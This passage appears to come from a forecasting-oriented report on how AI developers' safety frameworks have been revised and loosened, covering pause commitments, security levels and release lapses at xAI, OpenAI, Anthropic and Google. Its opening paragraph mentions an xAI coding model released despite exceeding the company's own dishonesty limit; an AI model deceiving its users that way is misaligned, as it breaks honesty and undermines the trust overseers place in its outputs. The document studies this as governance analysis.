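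Three releases do suggest that developers have become less careful. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and GPT-5.3-Codex with protections that may not have met its framework's standard. Hurrying to keep up with rivals could explain all three lapses, but nobody has shown that it does. The lapses also don't establish a decline, because outsiders have no comparable record of how careful the same companies were in 2023.

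A developer can also weaken its safety practice by failing to add the protection that a more dangerous model needs, even if it removes no existing safeguard. This is most likely at Anthropic, which no longer promises a fixed level of security for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic did delay to improve its security, but this made up for only part of the difference.

### What a forecaster can infer

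The frameworks changed in occasional large revisions, so a steady rate of decay fits the record badly. If every promise lost 3% of its strength each month, OpenAI's framework would have lost almost half its strength between April 2025 and December 2026, but its text did not change. Before that, OpenAI had left its first framework alone for 16 months and then changed dozens of provisions in a day. Anthropic kept its commitment to pause for 29 months, adding one large exception after 13, and then removed the commitment in a single revision.

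The five developers have revised their frameworks at least seventeen times. Three of those revisions, two by Google and one by Anthropic, softened or removed an explicit rule on stopping development. In June 2026 xAI added such a rule. A forecaster should therefore separately estimate how likely a developer is to rewrite its framework in a given period and which provisions it would change. Seventeen revisions by five companies are too few to estimate a precise rate, especially since Anthropic made almost half of them.

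Developers have since strengthened their frameworks in some ways, but they have mostly not restored what they removed. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews, two months after dropping the commitment to pause. Its later delay was voluntary, and the company can end it at any time. So forecasters should not assume that a developer will behave recklessly because it dropped a promise, or that it will reinstate the promise because it chose to delay.

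The most useful warning sign of a loosening is a burdensome promise that is about to apply. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders eight days before it first activated ASL-3, and gave up its pause commitment when it expected to reach the next thresholds within about two years. Forecasters should expect a loosening to be much more likely than usual when a developer is close to a threshold, lacks the safeguards it promised and has a rival a few months behind. They should expect it to be less likely for duties to publish or test, which take less time, and for rules that a regulator can enforce on every competitor.

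A clear change in the lead would best test the competition hypothesis. If Anthropic gained the kind of lead that would trigger its promise to delay, and used it to build the missing safeguards, that would be good evidence that competition had kept it from building them earlier. If it didn't delay, unworkable standards or the desire for revenue would better explain the loosening.
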